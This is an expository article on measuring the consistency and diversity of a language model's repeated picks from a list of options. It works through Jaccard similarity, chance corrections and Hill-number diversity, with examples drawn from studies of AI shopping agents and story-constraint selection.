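# Measuring the consistency and diversity of a language model's repeated choices

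## What a repeated selection experiment is

In a repeated selection experiment, researchers give a language model a list of options, ask it to pick from the list, and record its picks. They then repeat the task from the start, often a hundred times or more. The picks usually differ between repetitions. Consistency scores measure how alike the choices are across repetitions, and diversity scores measure how widely and evenly the choices spread over the list. Researchers have used the method to find out, for example, what AI shopping agents buy and which elements of plot and style a model favours when it plans a story.

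### How one prompt yields different answers

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or parts of words.) *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a model that reads "So long and thanks for" and assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, the software draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the phrase, and runs the model again on the longer phrase. If it draws "all", "the" becomes the most likely next word, with a probability of 0.77. This repeats until the model produces a marker that ends the answer.

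Because of the random draw, one prompt can lead to different answers. The phrase continues with "all" in roughly 44 attempts out of 100 and with "the" in 33, and the texts then diverge because each new word changes the probabilities of the words after it. Software can instead always take the most probable word. This is called greedy decoding, and it gives the same text every time if the model and the prompt stay the same. Jurafsky and Martin note that people rarely use it with large models because the text is generic and repetitive.

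Most systems sample, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the sampling favours likely words. At temperature 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. Lower temperatures make the most likely words even more likely. In the textbook example, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1. Another setting, top-p, excludes the least likely words, and at 1.0 it excludes none.

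Ansari (2026) points out in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* that, with a fixed prompt and no earlier conversation, a model defines exactly one probability distribution over its possible answers, and repeated sampling only estimates that distribution. Ansari asked models for a random whole number within a range and calculated the probability of each number directly, by adding up the probabilities of its usual spellings. As a check, he also sampled 5,000 answers from one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, for the range 1 to 30. The calculation gave the most likely number, 15, a probability of 0.579 among valid answers, and the sample gave 0.587.

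Sampling makes variation possible but does not guarantee it. When Ansari began the answer of a version of Google's Gemma model with the word "Answer", the model put practically all of its probability on 17. Repeated runs with that opening would almost always give 17, even with sampling on.

Direct calculation is practical when there are thirty possible answers. It is infeasible for a task such as picking 20 options from a list of 200, which allows about 1.6 × 10²⁷ different selections, so researchers have to repeat the task and count the results.

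### Runs, cells, frequencies and shares

A *run* is one independent answer to the selection task, given in a fresh session so that the model's input contains none of its earlier answers. A *cell* is the set of all runs with the same model, instruction and settings, and R is the number of runs in it. The *pool* is the fixed list of N options. The *budget*, m, is the number of options the model must pick in each run.

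Two fractions describe how popular an option is within a cell. Its *selection frequency*, q, is the fraction of runs in which the model picks it. Its *selection share*, p, is its part of all the picks in the cell taken together. If every run contains m picks, the cell contains R × m picks in total, and so

p = q / m.

Suppose a cell has 160 runs of 20 picks each, and one option appears in 80 runs. Its selection frequency is 80/160, or 0.5, and its selection share is 80/3,200, or 0.025, because the runs contain 3,200 picks in total. Across all options, the selection frequencies add up to m, which is 20 here, and the selection shares add up to 1. Since a run can include an option only once, no share can exceed 1/m, or 0.05. Even a model that made the same selection every time would therefore spread its picks evenly over 20 options.

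### One pick, a fixed number or a free number

In the simplest task, the model picks one item. The budget is then 1, frequency and share are equal, and two runs either agree completely or not at all. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that displayed eight products and had AI agents buy one. They treated the selection frequencies as market shares. Among fitness watches, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 bought one Fitbit model 45% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash bought it about 25% of the time.

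A single-pick task can also work without a printed list. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, gave 105 models prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each. The pool for that prompt is whatever trees a model can name, and nobody knows its size.

In other tasks, the model must pick a fixed number of options greater than one. The picks from two runs can then partly overlap. With 20 picks per run, for example, two runs can have anywhere from 0 to 20 options in common. Every run also contributes the same number of picks to the totals.

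If the model can choose how many options to pick, the number it picks is also a result, and it complicates the others. A run with forty picks counts four times as much in the pooled shares as a run with ten. In the formula p = q/m, m must be replaced by the average number of picks per run. Two runs of different lengths can never match completely, even if the longer one contains every option in the shorter.

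In *Style over Story*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) tried both versions on the same list of 200 options, once with "no minimum or maximum" number of picks and once with exactly 20. They used the fixed number in their main experiment because the models behaved more stably and the statistics were simpler. Switching between the two rules changed any one category's share of the picks by at most about three percentage points.

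### Why researchers ask for choices and not essays

When a model chooses from a printed list, each option is the same in every run, so anyone can count how often it is chosen. If researchers instead asked for a hundred stories, they would have to decide when two stories are alike, and the answer would depend on wording, length and the model's writing skill as well as its choice of subject. With a list, a model that writes clumsy dialogue can still pick a story built on dialogue. Jung and colleagues describe this approach as a way to "isolate preference from production capacity".

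Parikh encountered the difficulty with free text in a pilot study. He first measured how far apart the models' answers were using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that software can compute distances between them. Inspection showed that the model ernie-4.5 looked like the clearest outlier in content on this measure because of its wordiness and formatting. When Parikh restricted the models to one word, ernie-4.5 was in the more conventional half of the field and gave no answer unique to it.

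Restricting answers to one word can change the choice. Parikh repeated the prompts without the one-word rule, and "Oak" remained the leading tree, with 94% of answers under the rule and 95% without it. For painters, however, Picasso led among the one-word answers and Vincent van Gogh among the free replies. Selection is also a proxy, according to Jung and colleagues, who leave open whether the stories a model writes would follow the preferences it shows when it picks from a list.

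### A different procedure called self-consistency

Repeated sampling is also used in *self-consistency decoding*, a different technique with a confusingly similar name. A model works through the same problem several times, and the software returns the most common final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method for problems with one correct answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a vote over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5% to 74.4%.

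The vote works because correct reasoning tends to lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the correct answer can win even if the model reaches it in only 30% of its attempts, provided the wrong answers vary enough. The method is still standard textbook material, for example in *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025).

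Self-consistency decoding takes a vote among a model's varied answers and keeps only the winner. A repeated selection experiment measures the variation itself, and there is usually no correct answer for a vote to find. Some researchers add to the confusion by using "self-consistency" in its everyday sense. Parikh, for example, uses it to mean the degree to which a model repeats its own answers, which is much closer to what consistency scores measure.

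### The KAIST experiment

A detailed example of a fixed-budget experiment comes from a group at KAIST, a research university in South Korea. *Style over Story* describes the method and the list of options. A second paper from the group, *Narrative Landscape* (Jung, Choi and colleagues, 2026), applies consistency and diversity scores to the same task.

The pool consists of 200 "narrative constraints", each a short specification for a story. There are 50 each for Event, Style, Character and Setting, and each of these groups has five categories of ten constraints. One Setting constraint places the story in a time when "lives, worlds, or destinies repeat", and one Character constraint describes a protagonist who competes cautiously, torn between wanting to succeed and fearing failure. The researchers aimed for 15 to 20 words per constraint and parallel grammar within each category, so that no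 constraint would stand out because of its form. One category departs from that rule with instructions such as "Write like Han Kang", which are only a few words long and name a real author.

In every run, the model receives all 200 constraints without the group labels. Its instructions are to select exactly 20 that it considers most useful for writing a single fictional narrative, give a reason for each, and end with a paragraph on how well the selection fits together. The scores use only the picks, but the reasons still matter because the model writes its answer in order, producing each pick from text that includes its earlier picks and reasons. The 20 picks in a run are therefore not independent draws.

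Six models took part, all of them 2025 versions: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen-Max. The researchers set temperature and top-p to 1.0 throughout. Each model worked under three types of instruction, which cast it in different roles:

- Basic: a writer who completes narratives on request.
- Quality-focused: a highly skilled writer known for technical excellence.
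- Creativity-focused: an innovative writer who breaks conventional rules and aims for stories unlike any before.

The experiment has 18 cells, one for each combination of six models and three instruction types. Each cell has 160 runs, for a total of 2,880 runs and 57,600 picks. The figure of 160 is based on a calculation in *Style over Story*, which estimated that 154 runs per group were needed to reliably detect when the models chose one category of constraints 1.5 times as often as another. The calculation covered the make-up of the selections, not how precisely 160 runs estimate a consistency or diversity score.

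Each run uses an isolated session and presents the 200 constraints in a new random order. A "fixed prompt" therefore keeps the same wording throughout a cell, but the order of the options changes, so a model almost certainly never receives the same complete text twice. In Ansari's terms, each ordering has its own probability distribution, and the selection frequencies in a cell estimate the average of these distributions.

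Without shuffling, a constraint could look popular merely because of its place in the list. Allouah and colleagues found that all three of their main shopping models favoured products in the top row of the page, though the models differed in which columns they favoured. They also found that telling an agent to ignore position made little difference. Shuffling evens out the advantage of position over many runs, but it can also make any two runs differ more than they would with a fixed order.

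Jung and colleagues repeat the choices to profile a model's "dispositions", which they define as "stable, model-specific regularities in output under repeated, controlled elicitation". AI companies deliberately train traits such as curiosity into their models, and the group argues that researchers should be able to observe the resulting tendencies. Earlier studies often gave models personality questionnaires, but the resulting profiles were unstable when researchers repeated the test or reworded the questions. The KAIST group instead looks for regularities in what a model picks, rather than in how it describes itself.

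### A small data set for working through the scores

A cell with 3,200 picks is too large to check by hand. An invented cell with three runs is enough to show the arithmetic. The pool has ten options, A to J, so N = 10. The budget is m = 3, and the R = 3 runs are

{A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, E, F}.

The cell contains nine picks, which give the following frequencies and shares.

| Option | Runs that include it | Selection frequency q | Selection share p |
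|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 3/9 |
| B | 2 | 2/3 | 2/9 |
| C, D, E and F, each | 1 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| G, H, I and J, each | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The frequencies add up to 3, which is the budget, and the shares add up to 1. The table does not show which options the model picked together. The runs {A, B, E}, {A, B, F} and {A, C, D} would produce the same figures, although none of them appears in the original cell.

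## How much two runs overlap: Jaccard similarity and its chance level

Researchers usually measure consistency by comparing the runs of a cell two at a time and averaging the results. A common way to compare two runs is *Jaccard similarity*, J, the number of options the runs share divided by the number that appear in either. Identical runs have a J of 1, and runs with no options in common have a J of 0.

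In the small example with three runs, {A, B, C} and {A, B, D} share two of the four options that appear in either run, so J is 2/4, or 0.5. Each of these runs shares one option out of five with {A, E, F}, so J is 0.2 for both of those pairs. The mean Jaccard similarity of the cell is (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3, or 0.3. A cell with R runs has R(R − 1)/2 pairs, so a KAIST cell with 160 runs has 12,720.

With a fixed budget, two runs that share s options contain 2m − s different options between them, and therefore

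J = s / (2m − s).

Jaccard values are lower than many readers would expect. Two runs of 20 picks each that share half their picks score 10/30, or 0.33. To score at least 0.5, they must share at least 14 of the 20.

### One pick per run

When the model picks a single item, the mean Jaccard similarity is simply the fraction of pairs of runs that match. Nobody has to go through the pairs to find it. If n runs picked a certain option, each of them matches n − 1 others, which makes n(n − 1) matches with every pair counted twice. The total number of pairs, also counted twice, is R(R − 1). The agreement is therefore

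sum of n(n − 1) over all options / R(R − 1).

Suppose a model names a tree ten times and answers "oak" six times and "maple" four times. The agreement is (6 × 5 + 4 × 3)/(10 × 9), or 0.47.

Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, used this formula on open-ended answers. They had six models translate 15 software requirements into logical formulas, five times each, and grouped equivalent formulas together. If three of the five formulas were equivalent and the other two matched nothing, the score would be (3 × 2)/(5 × 4), or 0.3. They point out that the calculation is identical to *per-item agreement*, which the statistician Joseph Fleiss published in 1971 to measure the fraction of pairs of raters who put an item in the same category. Here each run is a rater, the prompt is the item and the possible answers are the categories.

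A simpler score is the share of the most common answer, which is 60% in the tree example. It doesn't depend on how the remaining answers are spread. If the other four answers had been four different trees, the share of "oak" would still be 60%, but the agreement would drop from 0.47 to 0.33.

### Dice overlap and ordered lists

*Dice overlap* is twice the number of shared options, divided by the combined length of the two lists. With a fixed budget, this equals s/m, the fraction of picks the two runs share. The three pairs in the small example have Dice overlaps of 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, with a mean of 0.44.

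For any single pair, Jaccard similarity (J) can be computed from Dice overlap (D), and vice versa, because J = D/(2 − D). Their averages can still rank two cells differently, because each additional shared pick raises J by more than the last. For example, one cell might have four runs of 20 picks, of which three are identical and the fourth shares no picks with them. Three of the six pairs then score 1 and three score 0 on both measures, so both means are 0.5. If the four runs in another cell, also of 20 picks, all share the same 11 picks and no two share any others, every pair has a Dice overlap of 11/20, or 0.55, and a Jaccard similarity of 11/29, or about 0.38. The second cell has the higher mean Dice overlap but the lower mean Jaccard similarity. A high mean Jaccard similarity can therefore come from a few nearly identical runs among otherwise different ones.

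Both scores ignore the order of the picks. This suits the KAIST task, because Jung and colleagues told the models that the order of their selections did not matter. If a model has to rank the options, a measure such as Spearman's rank correlation is more suitable. It is calculated from the squared differences between each option's positions in the two lists, and equals 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

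Alaiz-Rodríguez and Parnell (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Quantify the Stability of Feature Selection*, object that Spearman's measure and the similar Kendall's tau give a disagreement at the bottom of a list as much weight as one at the top. They convert each ranking into a set of weights that is largest for the first positions, then compare the weights using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Their score also works for lists that rank only the top few options. They report that it corrects for chance agreement, which plain Jaccard similarity does not.

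### What a random chooser scores

A Jaccard similarity of 0.33 can mean strong agreement or none at all. Suppose a chooser picks m options uniformly at random, and then does so again. Each option in the first run has a probability of m/N of appearing in the second. Since the first run has m options, the two runs share

m × m/N = m²/N

options on average. With 20 picks from a pool of 200, that is 2 options, and the Jaccard similarity is about 2/38, or 0.05. With 100 picks from the same pool, random runs share 50 options and score about 50/150, or 0.33. A score of 0.33 therefore means that runs of 20 picks share ten options, five times as many as chance would produce. For runs of 100 picks, it is what someone would get by drawing options out of a hat.

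The exact chance level is slightly higher than these figures, because the number of shared options varies from pair to pair and the high values raise J more than the low values reduce it. To find it, one calculates the probability of each possible overlap and averages the corresponding values of J. For three picks from ten, the probabilities are 35/120 for no shared option, 63/120 for one, 21/120 for two and 1/120 for three. The average J is

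(63 × 0.2 + 21 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 120 = 0.20.

The mean of 0.3 in the small example is less impressive when compared with this figure, because two of its three pairs score 0.2, almost exactly what two random runs would score on average.

### Kuncheva's correction

The same mathematical problem arises in *feature selection*, a step in building programs that make predictions from data. For example, a medical researcher may measure thousands of genes in each patient and want an algorithm to pick the few that best predict a disease. If the algorithm picks very different genes when the sample of patients changes slightly, its picks are probably due to chance. Researchers check for this by running the algorithm on many resampled versions of the data and measuring how similar the selections are, a property they call *stability*. The genes correspond to the pool, and each repetition corresponds to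 a run. A language model's picks vary for a different reason, but the same formulas apply because they use only the lists of picks.

In 2007, Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, proposed a correction for chance that has since become one of the most widely used measures in the field. It has the general form

(observed overlap − expected overlap) / (maximum overlap − expected overlap).

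For runs with a fixed budget, the expected overlap is m²/N and the maximum is m, so the index for a cell is

(mean overlap − m²/N) / (m − m²/N).

Identical runs score 1 and random runs score 0 on average. Runs that overlap less than chance score below 0.

In the small example, the pairs share 2, 1 and 1 options, so the mean overlap is 4/3, or about 1.33. With random choice, the expected overlap would be 0.9. The index is (1.33 − 0.9)/(3 − 0.9), or about 0.21, which puts the cell roughly a fifth of the way from random choice to perfect repetition.

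Kuncheva showed why the correction is needed with ten random orderings of ten features. She took the first few features of each ordering and gradually increased how many she took. Although every selection was random, the uncorrected Jaccard similarity rose with the number of features selected, while her index stayed around zero.

The correction depends on the size of the pool, and researchers decide what goes into it. If someone added ten options to the small example and the model never picked them, the three runs would be the same and their mean Jaccard similarity would still be 0.3, but the expected overlap would fall from 0.9 to 0.45 and Kuncheva's index would rise from 0.21 to 0.35. In a sense this is right, because agreeing on three options out of twenty is harder than agreeing on three out of ten. But adding options that no model would pick also makes every model look more consistent.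 When the pool has no known size, as when Parikh asked models to name a tree, researchers cannot calculate the correction.

### Lists of different lengths

When the model decides how many options to pick, differences in list length limit the Jaccard similarity two runs can reach. A run of 10 picks and a run of 40 can score at most 10/40, or 0.25. Longer lists also raise the chance level. Two random runs of 10 picks from a pool of 200 share half an option on average and score about 0.03, while two random runs of 40 picks share eight and score about 0.11. A model that makes long lists will therefore tend to look more consistent than one that makes short lists, even if neither has any preferences.

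Kuncheva's index is undefined for lists of unequal length. Bommert and Rahnenführer (2020), in *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features*, give a version that works for them. If the two runs contain a and b options, the expected overlap is ab/N, and they use the square root of ab as the maximum:

(overlap − ab/N) / (√(ab) − ab/N).

For the lists of 10 and 40 picks, with the shorter list entirely inside the longer one, this gives (10 − 2)/(20 − 2), or 0.44. If the maximum were instead the length of the shorter list, which is the most that two lists can share, the score would be (10 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 1. That is the score for identical runs, even though these two clearly differ.

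All these measures also treat two almost identical options as completely different, a weakness that is Bommert and Rahnenführer's main concern. In the KAIST list, for example, one constraint sets the story in digital environments shaped by code, and another sets it in digital rooms shaped by code. If a model chose the first in one run and the second in another, the measured overlap would fall although the choice had hardly changed. Bommert and Rahnenführer's adjusted measures count two different options as a match if their similarity exceeds a threshold. The result then depends on the threshold and the similarity measure, both of which the researcher has to choose.

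### Five properties and a general measure

By early 2018 there were at least 15 measures of stability in use. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, repeat a warning from earlier work that so much choice may draw researchers towards whichever measure makes their own algorithm look most stable. To judge the measures, they list five properties that a good one should have:

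- **Fully defined:** it works for any collection of runs, including runs of different lengths.
- **Strict monotonicity:** it falls as the selection of individual options varies more from run to run.
- **Bounds:** its upper and lower limits do not depend on the size of the pool or the number of picks.
- **Maximum:** it reaches its highest value if all runs are identical, and only then.
- **Correction for chance:** its expected value for random choosers is constant, whatever the number of picks.

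None of the 15 measures met all five requirements. According to Nogueira and colleagues, Jaccard similarity and Dice overlap fail only the requirement to correct for chance. Kuncheva's index fails only the requirement to be fully defined.

However, their verdict on Jaccard and monotonicity is too generous. J rises with the overlap of any single pair, but mean J can be lower even when mean overlap is higher. Nogueira and colleagues prove that, with a fixed budget, a higher mean overlap is equivalent to less variation in the selection of options. In the two cells of four runs described earlier, the cell whose runs all share 11 picks has a mean overlap of 11, compared with 10 for the cell with three identical runs, yet its mean Jaccard similarity is lower.

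The measure they propose instead starts from the selection frequencies. For each option, it uses the sample variance

v = R/(R − 1) × q(1 − q),

which is zero if the model always or never picks the option and largest if it picks the option in half the runs. The stability of the cell is

1 − (mean of v over all N options) / ((m/N) × (1 − m/N)).

The denominator is the variance a random chooser would produce. If the number of picks isn't fixed, m is the average number of picks per run.

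In the small example, A has zero variance because every run includes it, and so do G to J because no run includes them. Each of the other five options has a variance of 3/2 × 2/9, or 1/3. The mean over all ten options is 0.167, the denominator is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, and the stability is 1 − 0.167/0.21, or about 0.21. This equals Kuncheva's index, and Nogueira and colleagues prove that the two always agree when the budget is fixed. Their formula is quicker to calculate because it needs only the frequencies, without comparing pairs of runs.

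They also prove that, with two categories, their measure equals *Fleiss' kappa*, a chance-corrected score of agreement among raters. Here each run is a rater that sorts every option in the pool into "picked" or "not picked". They used this link to derive confidence intervals by adapting existing statistical theory.

A later paper, *Stability Properties of Feature Selection Measures* (2024), proves that the new measure may itself violate monotonicity, one of the five properties, but satisfies a different form of it. This should not matter with a fixed budget, because the denominator is then constant and the score falls whenever the total variance rises. With a free budget, the denominator also changes with the average number of picks, so comparing scores from models with very different list lengths requires more care.

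### Ten models on the KAIST task

An experiment at KAIST shows what these scores look like for recent models. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied whether models favour their own work when they act as judges. They needed material whose writing style did not reveal its author, so they had ten models each pick 20 constraints from the list of 200. Each model did this 30 times, at temperature 1.0 if it had that setting. Five of the models are commercial and five are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them.

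Thirty runs form 435 pairs. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of their Jaccard similarities, as Chae and colleagues report them. They also report each model's lowest and highest similarity, which convert exactly into numbers of shared picks because every run has 20 picks. The last column is an estimate of Kuncheva's index, calculated from the mean and standard deviation.

| Model | Mean Jaccard | Standard deviation | Fewest and most shared picks | Kuncheva's index (approx.) |
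|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.405 | 0.092 | 5 to 16 | 0.52 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.247 | 0.091 | 2 to 15 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.235 | 0.079 | 1 to 14 | 0.30 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.221 | 0.069 | 3 to 12 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.218 | 0.086 | 1 to 13 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.190 | 0.093 | 1 to 15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.153 | 0.064 | 0 to 11 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.136 | 0.062 | 0 to 12 | 0.15 |
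| Grok 4.3 | 0.120 | 0.060 | 0 to 10 | 0.12 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.072 | 0.040 | 0 to 7 | 0.04 |

GPT-5.5 is much more consistent than the other models. Two of its runs share about 11 of their 20 picks on average, compared with about eight for Llama 4 Maverick, the next most consistent model. Overlap also varies widely within each model. Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs share about six picks on average, but one pair shares 15 and another only one.

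Nogueira and colleagues borrow a scale from work on agreement among raters, on which values below 0.40 are poor and values above 0.75 are excellent. Only GPT-5.5 scores above the poor range. These cutoffs are a convention, though, and low agreement is not a defect in a task with many good answers. A novelist planning 30 stories, for example, probably wouldn't want the same 20 ingredients in each.

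Chae and colleagues ran a permutation test to see whether the models scored above chance. They simulated uniform random selection from the 200 constraints 10,000 times and got an average Jaccard similarity of 0.054, with 95% of the results between 0.051 and 0.058. All ten models scored above this chance level with p < 0.0001, which means that random selection would produce a score that high less than once in 10,000 attempts.

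The effect can be small even when the p-value is this small. Mistral Large 3's runs share about 2.6 picks on average, while random runs share 2. If a model never picked 50 of the constraints and chose at random from the other 150, two of its runs would share 20²/150, or about 2.7, picks on average, and its mean Jaccard similarity would be about 0.073. Mistral Large 3 scored 0.072, so a model can easily pass the test by ignoring a quarter of the list and picking at random from the rest.

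## How widely choices spread: Gini–Simpson diversity and the effective number

Researchers measure diversity by pooling the picks from all the runs in a cell and looking at how the selection shares are distributed over the options. The simplest diversity score is *richness*, the number of different options the model picked at least once. In the small example with the runs {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, E, F}, richness is 6. Richness ignores how often each option was picked, so a model that named "oak" 999 times and "maple" once would have the same richness, 2, as a model that named each tree 500 times. Most other diversity scores therefore take the shares into account.

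### The chance that two picks match

Imagine writing the nine picks of the small example on slips of paper. Three slips say A, two say B, and C, D, E and F have one slip each. Someone draws a slip at random, puts it back and draws again. The chance of drawing A both times is 3/9 × 3/9, or 9/81. For B it is 4/81, and for each of the other four letters it is 1/81. The chance that the two slips match is therefore

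(9 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 81 = 17/81,

or about 0.21. This is the sum of the squared selection shares, and two common diversity scores are based on it. The *Gini–Simpson index*, GS, is the chance that the two slips differ:

GS = 1 − (sum of p²) = 64/81 = 0.79.

The *effective number*, EN, is one divided by the sum:

EN = 1 / (sum of p²) = 81/17 = 4.76.

An EN of 4.76 means the picks are as diverse as if the model had used 4.76 options equally often. If K options are equally common, each has a share of 1/K, so the chance of a match is K × (1/K)² = 1/K, and EN is K. When some options are more common than others, matches become more likely and EN falls below richness, which is 6 here.

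The sum of squared shares comes from *Measurement of Diversity* (Simpson, 1949), where Simpson called it a measure of concentration. It equals 1 if all individuals belong to one group, and reaches its minimum, 1/K, if all K groups are equally common. Two similar measures already existed, one from a study of literary vocabulary, but their inventors had defined them as calculations on a sample. Simpson wanted a measure of the whole population that could be estimated from a sample.

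Simpson's estimate is the chance that two individuals match when the first is not put back. This is the agreement formula that Newcomb and Ochoa applied to software requirements, but it counts picks instead of runs. In the small example it gives (3 × 2 + 2 × 1)/(9 × 8), or 0.11, much lower than 0.21. The estimate assumes independent picks, but picks from the same run are not independent because a run cannot contain an option twice, so it is best suited to tasks with a single pick.

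*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) uses this formula to measure how often language models give their fictional characters the same names. The formula is a sum over names, so it can be split into one part for names that made up at least 2% of a model's names in a baseline sample and another for all other names. If a model stops using its old common names and starts repeating new ones, the second part rises. A count of names from a fixed list of clichés would miss this change, because the new names are not on the list.

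### Why an index is not itself a diversity

Because EN = 1/(1 − GS), GS and EN contain the same information and always rank cells in the same order. But they give very different impressions of how large a difference is. *Entropy and diversity* (Jost, 2006) argued that biologists had been confusing indices of diversity with diversity itself. Jost's analogy was that a sphere's radius is an index of its volume, but an engineer who used the radius in place of the volume would get dangerously wrong results.

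His main example compares two communities, one of sixteen equally common species and one of eight. In almost any biological context, the first can reasonably be called twice as diverse. Its EN is twice as high (16 compared with 8), but its GS is only 7% higher (0.9375 compared with 0.875). Shannon entropy, another popular index, also less than doubles, rising from 3 to 4. It can be understood as the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify a randomly drawn species.

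The argument also works when the species are not equally common. Suppose biologists divide every species into equal numbers of males and females and count each sex as a separate species. Intuitively, this doubles the diversity. The split halves every share, so each squared share falls to a quarter, but there are twice as many squares to add. This halves the sum of squares and doubles EN. If the options in the small example were split this way, EN would rise from 4.76 to 9.53, but GS would rise only from 0.79 to 0.90. Jost credits this *doubling property* to the ecologist M. O. Hill, who described it in 1973.

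An index without the property can lead to contradictions. In his slides *Why biologists should care about the mathematics of diversity*, Jost imagines twenty equally diverse islands with no species in common. Each island should account for a twentieth of the total diversity. With realistic figures for tropical trees, one island has a GS of 0.951 and all twenty together have a GS of 0.998. If GS measured the amount of diversity, protecting one island would save 95% of the total, but the nineteen unprotected islands would contain 99% of it. EN is 20.3 for one island and 406 for all twenty, so one island has 5% of the diversity and the other nineteen have 95%.

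The same mistake is easy to make with language models. If GS falls from 0.90 in one version of a model to 0.80 in the next, EN halves from 10 to 5, but the GS values could be misread as showing that the model kept 89% of its diversity. Jung and colleagues report EN alongside GS because GS "can compress differences".

Jost would keep the original indices, which can be the right choice for a particular question. For example, GS measures how often two picks would differ. But GS values can't be used to say that one set of choices is "twice as diverse" or "30% less diverse" than another.

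### The Hill family

EN belongs to a family of effective numbers that Hill described in 1973. Each member has an *order*, which controls how much weight the score gives to common options. Ecologists usually write the order as q, but q already stands for selection frequency here, so the formula uses a:

Hill number of order a = (sum of pᵃ)^(1/(1 − a)).

At order 0, every option that was picked at least once adds 1 to the sum, so the result is richness. At order 2, the result is one over the sum of squared shares, which is the EN defined above. The formula does not work at order 1 because it would require dividing by zero, but as the order approaches 1, the result approaches

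exp(−sum of p ln p),

the exponential of Shannon entropy. As the order grows without limit, the result approaches one over the largest share.

Suppose a model names a tree 100 times. It answers "oak" 70 times, and ten other trees three times each. The Hill numbers are:

- **Order 0:** the model named 11 different trees, so the result is 11.
- **Order 1:** the entropy is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 10 × 0.03 ln 0.03, or 1.30, and its exponential is 3.7.
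- **Order 2:** the sum of squared shares is 0.7² + 10 × 0.03², or 0.499, and the result is 2.0.

The table compares this cell with one in which a model answers "oak" 50 times and "maple" 50 times, and with the small example.

| Order | How to calculate it | Oak 70, ten others 3 each | Oak 50, maple 50 | Small example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Richness | 11 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | Exponential of entropy | 3.7 | 2 | 5.3 |
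| 2 | One over the sum of squared shares | 2.0 | 2 | 4.8 |
| Infinity | One over the largest share | 1.4 | 2 | 3 |

If all options are equally common, the effective number is the same at every order. Otherwise it falls as the order rises, and a steep fall means that a few options dominate. This is hard to see from the original indices. Jost gives the example of a community with a richness of 100, a Shannon entropy of 3.91 and a GS of 0.967, which convert to effective numbers of 100, 50 and 30.

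*Entropy and Diversity* (2020) proves that Hill numbers of every order satisfy the *replication principle*, which generalizes the doubling property. Under this principle, combining any number of equally large and equally diverse groups with nothing in common multiplies the diversity by the number of groups. According to a theorem in *Measuring Diversity in Heterogeneous Information Networks* (2020), Hill numbers are the only measures within a broad class of averages that satisfy the principle. Anyone who wants to say that one model is twice as diverse as another therefore has little choice but to use a Hill number, though they still have to choose its order.

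Jost considers order 1 special because it weights each option exactly by its share. Lower orders give extra weight to rare options, and higher orders give extra weight to common ones. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, chose order 1 to measure the variety of factual claims in the answers of 27 language models. They collected 1.7 million responses on 155 topics, broke them into 70 million claims and grouped the claims that meant the same thing. They rejected richness because it ignores how often a model makes each claim, and entropy because its logarithmic scale makes differences hard to interpret. With order 1, a model with double the score is effectively twice as diverse. They found that diversity had generally increased over three years, but every model was less diverse than a set of web pages from an ordinary search.

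### What the effective number hides

In the table, both tree-naming cells have an order-2 EN of about 2. One model names two trees equally often, while the other names one tree most of the time and ten others rarely. EN alone cannot distinguish these two patterns.

Order 2 is especially insensitive to rare choices. If a shopping agent buys one product 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, the sum of squared shares is 0.9801 + 0.0001, and EN is 1.02, barely above the value of 1 it would have if the agent bought only the first product. Yet over a million purchases, the second product would sell about 10,000 times. The order-1 number is also low, at 1.06, and only richness, at 2, clearly shows that there is a second product.

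In the KAIST experiment, for example, o4-mini with the Quality-focused instruction had an EN of 51.8, and GPT-4.1 with the Creativity-focused instruction had almost the same EN, 51.2. But over the same number of runs, o4-mini picked 143 different constraints and GPT-4.1 picked 188. EN alone does not show that GPT-4.1 used nearly the whole list, while o4-mini left more than a quarter of it unused.

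Which of two cells is more diverse can depend on the order. Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, describe a Caribbean coral reef where researchers found three fewer species in 2005 than in 1996. Diversity had fallen at order 0 but risen by the equivalent of two to three species at order 1 and above, because the remaining corals were more evenly distributed. Such reversals are common. Among 16 sites on the Norwegian seabed, Leinster and Cobbold found that the ranking depended on the order for at least 53 of the 120 possible pairs.

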